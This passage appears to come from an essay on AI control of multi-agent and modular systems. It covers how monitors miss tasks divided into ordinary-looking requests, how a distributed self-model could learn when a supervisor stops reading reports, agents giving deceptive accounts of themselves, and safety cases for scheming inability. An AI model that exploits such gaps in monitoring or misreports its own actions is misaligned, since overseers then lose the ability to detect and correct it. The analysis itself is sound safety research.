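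This kind of monitoring works well when one request is suspicious in itself. But when every request looks ordinary, as in the experiment with divided tasks, it works badly unless the monitor examines the whole job.

Independent checks are also weaker than they appear if the checkers are similar. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Many developers now build services on general-purpose models because adapting one is cheaper than training a narrow model from scratch. When thousands of services share a model, pressure to save resources does little to remove unneeded knowledge from it.

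The two positions overlap. Drexler sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, but thinks unwanted behaviour among stable components is easier to deal with than an agent that modifies itself. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate its external interactions.

Much then depends on whether anyone can see and control the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open networks with no central authority. Drexler's advantages are real under a single owner, who can collect every log and replace any part. The patchwork hypothesis is most worrying on open networks, where nobody can do either and dividing the work among many services may only make it harder to find out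 who is responsible.

### When absence in the parts carries over

The condition that a designer needs can be written down exactly. Let D be a fact that a dangerous choice would depend on, such as the day when the supervisor stops reading reports. Let R be everything that can reach the combiner before it acts, including its own program, its memory, its messages and the stores it can query. If

I(D; R) = 0,

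the choice cannot depend on D, by the data processing inequality. A module-by-module inspection checks something weaker, that each part of R taken alone has no information about D. The bridge shows that every part can pass while R as a whole settles the matter.

Designers can make R smaller with narrow typed channels, which carry only messages with fixed fields and a short list of permitted values. These channels keep out stray facts and planted instructions, but they don't prevent harmful combinations of permitted values, even when the only values are "up" and "down".

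Narrow channels can reduce performance. In the game with the hidden reward, cutting message capacity by about half also halved the agents' score. But fixed fields can also make a system more reliable. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that passes a vague request to a booking agent, which guesses the wrong departure airport. With a form, the empty airport field makes the booking agent stop and ask. Typed channels usually become less restrictive when someone adds a free-text notes field, which soon carries whatever the other fields leave out.

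A second condition is that the modules have no lasting store they can both write to and read from, so they can't accumulate evidence over many jobs. How much this hurts performance depends on the task. In Liu's games with hidden rules, replacing an agent's memory with short notes barely lowered scores in the easy games but cut them by more than half in the ten games with the largest drops.

Memory usually returns through logs. Engineers keep logs to investigate faults, then connect them to the system because they are useful. A log that modules can write to but not read would give auditors a record without restoring memory to the modules. Designers also have to consider traces outside the software, such as the robots' paint.

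Restricted retrieval limits which records a module can fetch and which it can fetch together. It would stop the dispatch system from joining the approvals table to the roster. A stricter version gives modules only placeholders, and a trusted program fills in the real values after checking permissions.

Useful work often needs the same kind of combination. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, examined 900 recorded runs from public tests of tool use and found that 42.6 per cent included a step that depended on several earlier abilities at once. Selective restrictions can also hinder harmless work. In the experiment with guarded tables, the defence that let Gemini 2.5 Pro block nearly all the sensitive questions also lowered success on harmless ones by 13 percentage points. Exceptions to restrictions accumulate, and a module without permission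 can ask one that has it. Reid and colleagues note that language models rarely question whether such a request is authorised.

The fourth condition, that the system contain no general-purpose combiner, limits what the system can do with the information in R. It has to apply to every module, because the HiddenBench controller had no information about the emergencies and the language models it directed combined the facts. In the same benchmark, groups that mostly failed to combine scattered facts were right less than half as often as a single model with all the facts, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a system without a combiner loses on tasks that require scattered facts. A company can break this condition in one software update by replacing hand-written routing rules with a language model.

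Finally, the whole system would pursue only short-range goals, because giving such goals to the modules alone is not enough. A system that only ever chooses the best next step can be competent without a model of what happens over longer periods, as Richens and colleagues showed for a single agent.

Restricting an agent rules out most of the work that people want agents for. Reid and colleagues report that organisations often get an agent past a risk assessment by tightly restricting what it can do, which leaves mainly narrow, procedural uses. No study appears to have measured this loss separately from the other drawbacks. The restriction weakens when a customer's script feeds each result back in as the next request, or when managers tune the system against a yearly target.

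A system that met all five conditions could still combine facts. For example, the dispatch system's orchestrator could compare two switches. But the system could combine facts only in ways that its programmers had written down and an inspector could read. Conventional control software can often meet this standard, but an assistant built from language models, with memory and web access, is far from meeting it.

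### What inspectors can read

If a designer cannot prevent a distributed model from forming, the next best option is to keep it readable. This is easier with groups of language-model agents that communicate in text, because people can read their messages and question them directly. But Najarro and colleagues warn that the agents' accounts of themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking those accounts against other evidence.

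Readable files don't stop a problem from spreading. In *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment that Najarro and colleagues review, six agents kept their memories and routines in plain text files, and unsafe instructions still passed from one agent to another. Because the files were readable, researchers could follow what had happened, which would have been much harder if the agents had exchanged latent messages.

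A model spread over many stores can be hard to find even when each store is easy to read. Suppose a company has 50 files, all in plain English, and a self-model depends on four of them, as in the example of the switch reader. An inspector could read every file in an afternoon and still not notice which four belong together, because there are 230,300 ways to choose four files from 50.

Spera's method offers a partial solution. A program starts with the abilities or facts the system already has, applies every rule whose requirements are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. This is fast even for large systems. However, it finds only combinations covered by the listed rules, and a language model can combine facts in ways nobody thought to list.

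Reid and colleagues propose testing the reviewers as well. A company would periodically ask them to reconstruct what happened in a finished job and why, then measure how accurate they were and how long they took. If reviewers with complete logs cannot explain an ordinary delivery, the company should not rely on them to notice an unusual one.

### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that systems in those fields have clear boundaries and stable designs. An AI system's risks, by contrast, can change when developers alter the software around the model or use it in a new setting.

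A safety case that relies on a system lacking a world model would first have to define the system, a step that is easy to neglect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools and surrounding software. That ambiguity would defeat an argument about distributed models, because the missing model could be in whatever the definition left out.

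*AI Safety* (2026) observes that when engineers add monitors and safeguards to a system, the combination may become the system that needs assurance. For example, a monitor that reads every module's messages may be the first part to have all the pieces of a model.

The safety case would then have to name the facts that each danger depends on, list every route by which those facts could reach a decision, and show that the routes together don't supply them. The claim that the system has "no model of people" is too vague to test, but a joint probe could refute the claim that nothing reaching the scheduler predicts which plans the supervisor will leave unread. Swapping records would show whether the scheduler uses such information, provided the same test can detect a dependence that engineers have planted.

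Testing alone cannot guarantee that an unrestricted agent will do no harm. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that runs one program and then, only if that program finishes, a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will do harm, an inspector must predict whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Limits on memory, values and running time make the question answerable in principle. But even if the agent's context holds only ten one-digit entries, an inspector who can only observe its choices may have to check more than ten billion contexts. Access to the code does not make the general problem tractable.

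These results describe worst cases, but an inspector can check a 20-line orchestrator in a morning. The results are a reason to build systems simple enough to verify, and to be sceptical of anyone who offers to certify an arbitrary agent.

A safety case also has to specify when it expires. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the versions of the system and its models, the tools, the operating conditions and who has authority over what. It should also state which changes require new evidence. For a distributed model, those changes include a new store, a new field in a message, a wider search permission and a different orchestrator. Growth in the log should count too, because it can improve the system's world model without any change to the software.

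Current evaluations don't provide most of this evidence. Evaluators can test modules one at a time with established methods, which remains useful for finding a module that has the whole model. For assembled systems, Reid and colleagues find that existing methods rely on simplified simulations that differ widely from real use. Full tests are difficult because the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of agents, and identical starting points can lead to different results.

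*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations that deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges from their interaction, even if evaluators have found each agent safe. These organisations can test with the real stores, permissions and staff habits. The dispatch company could discover that its plans had drifted towards Fridays, but a laboratory testing the same software with an empty log could not.
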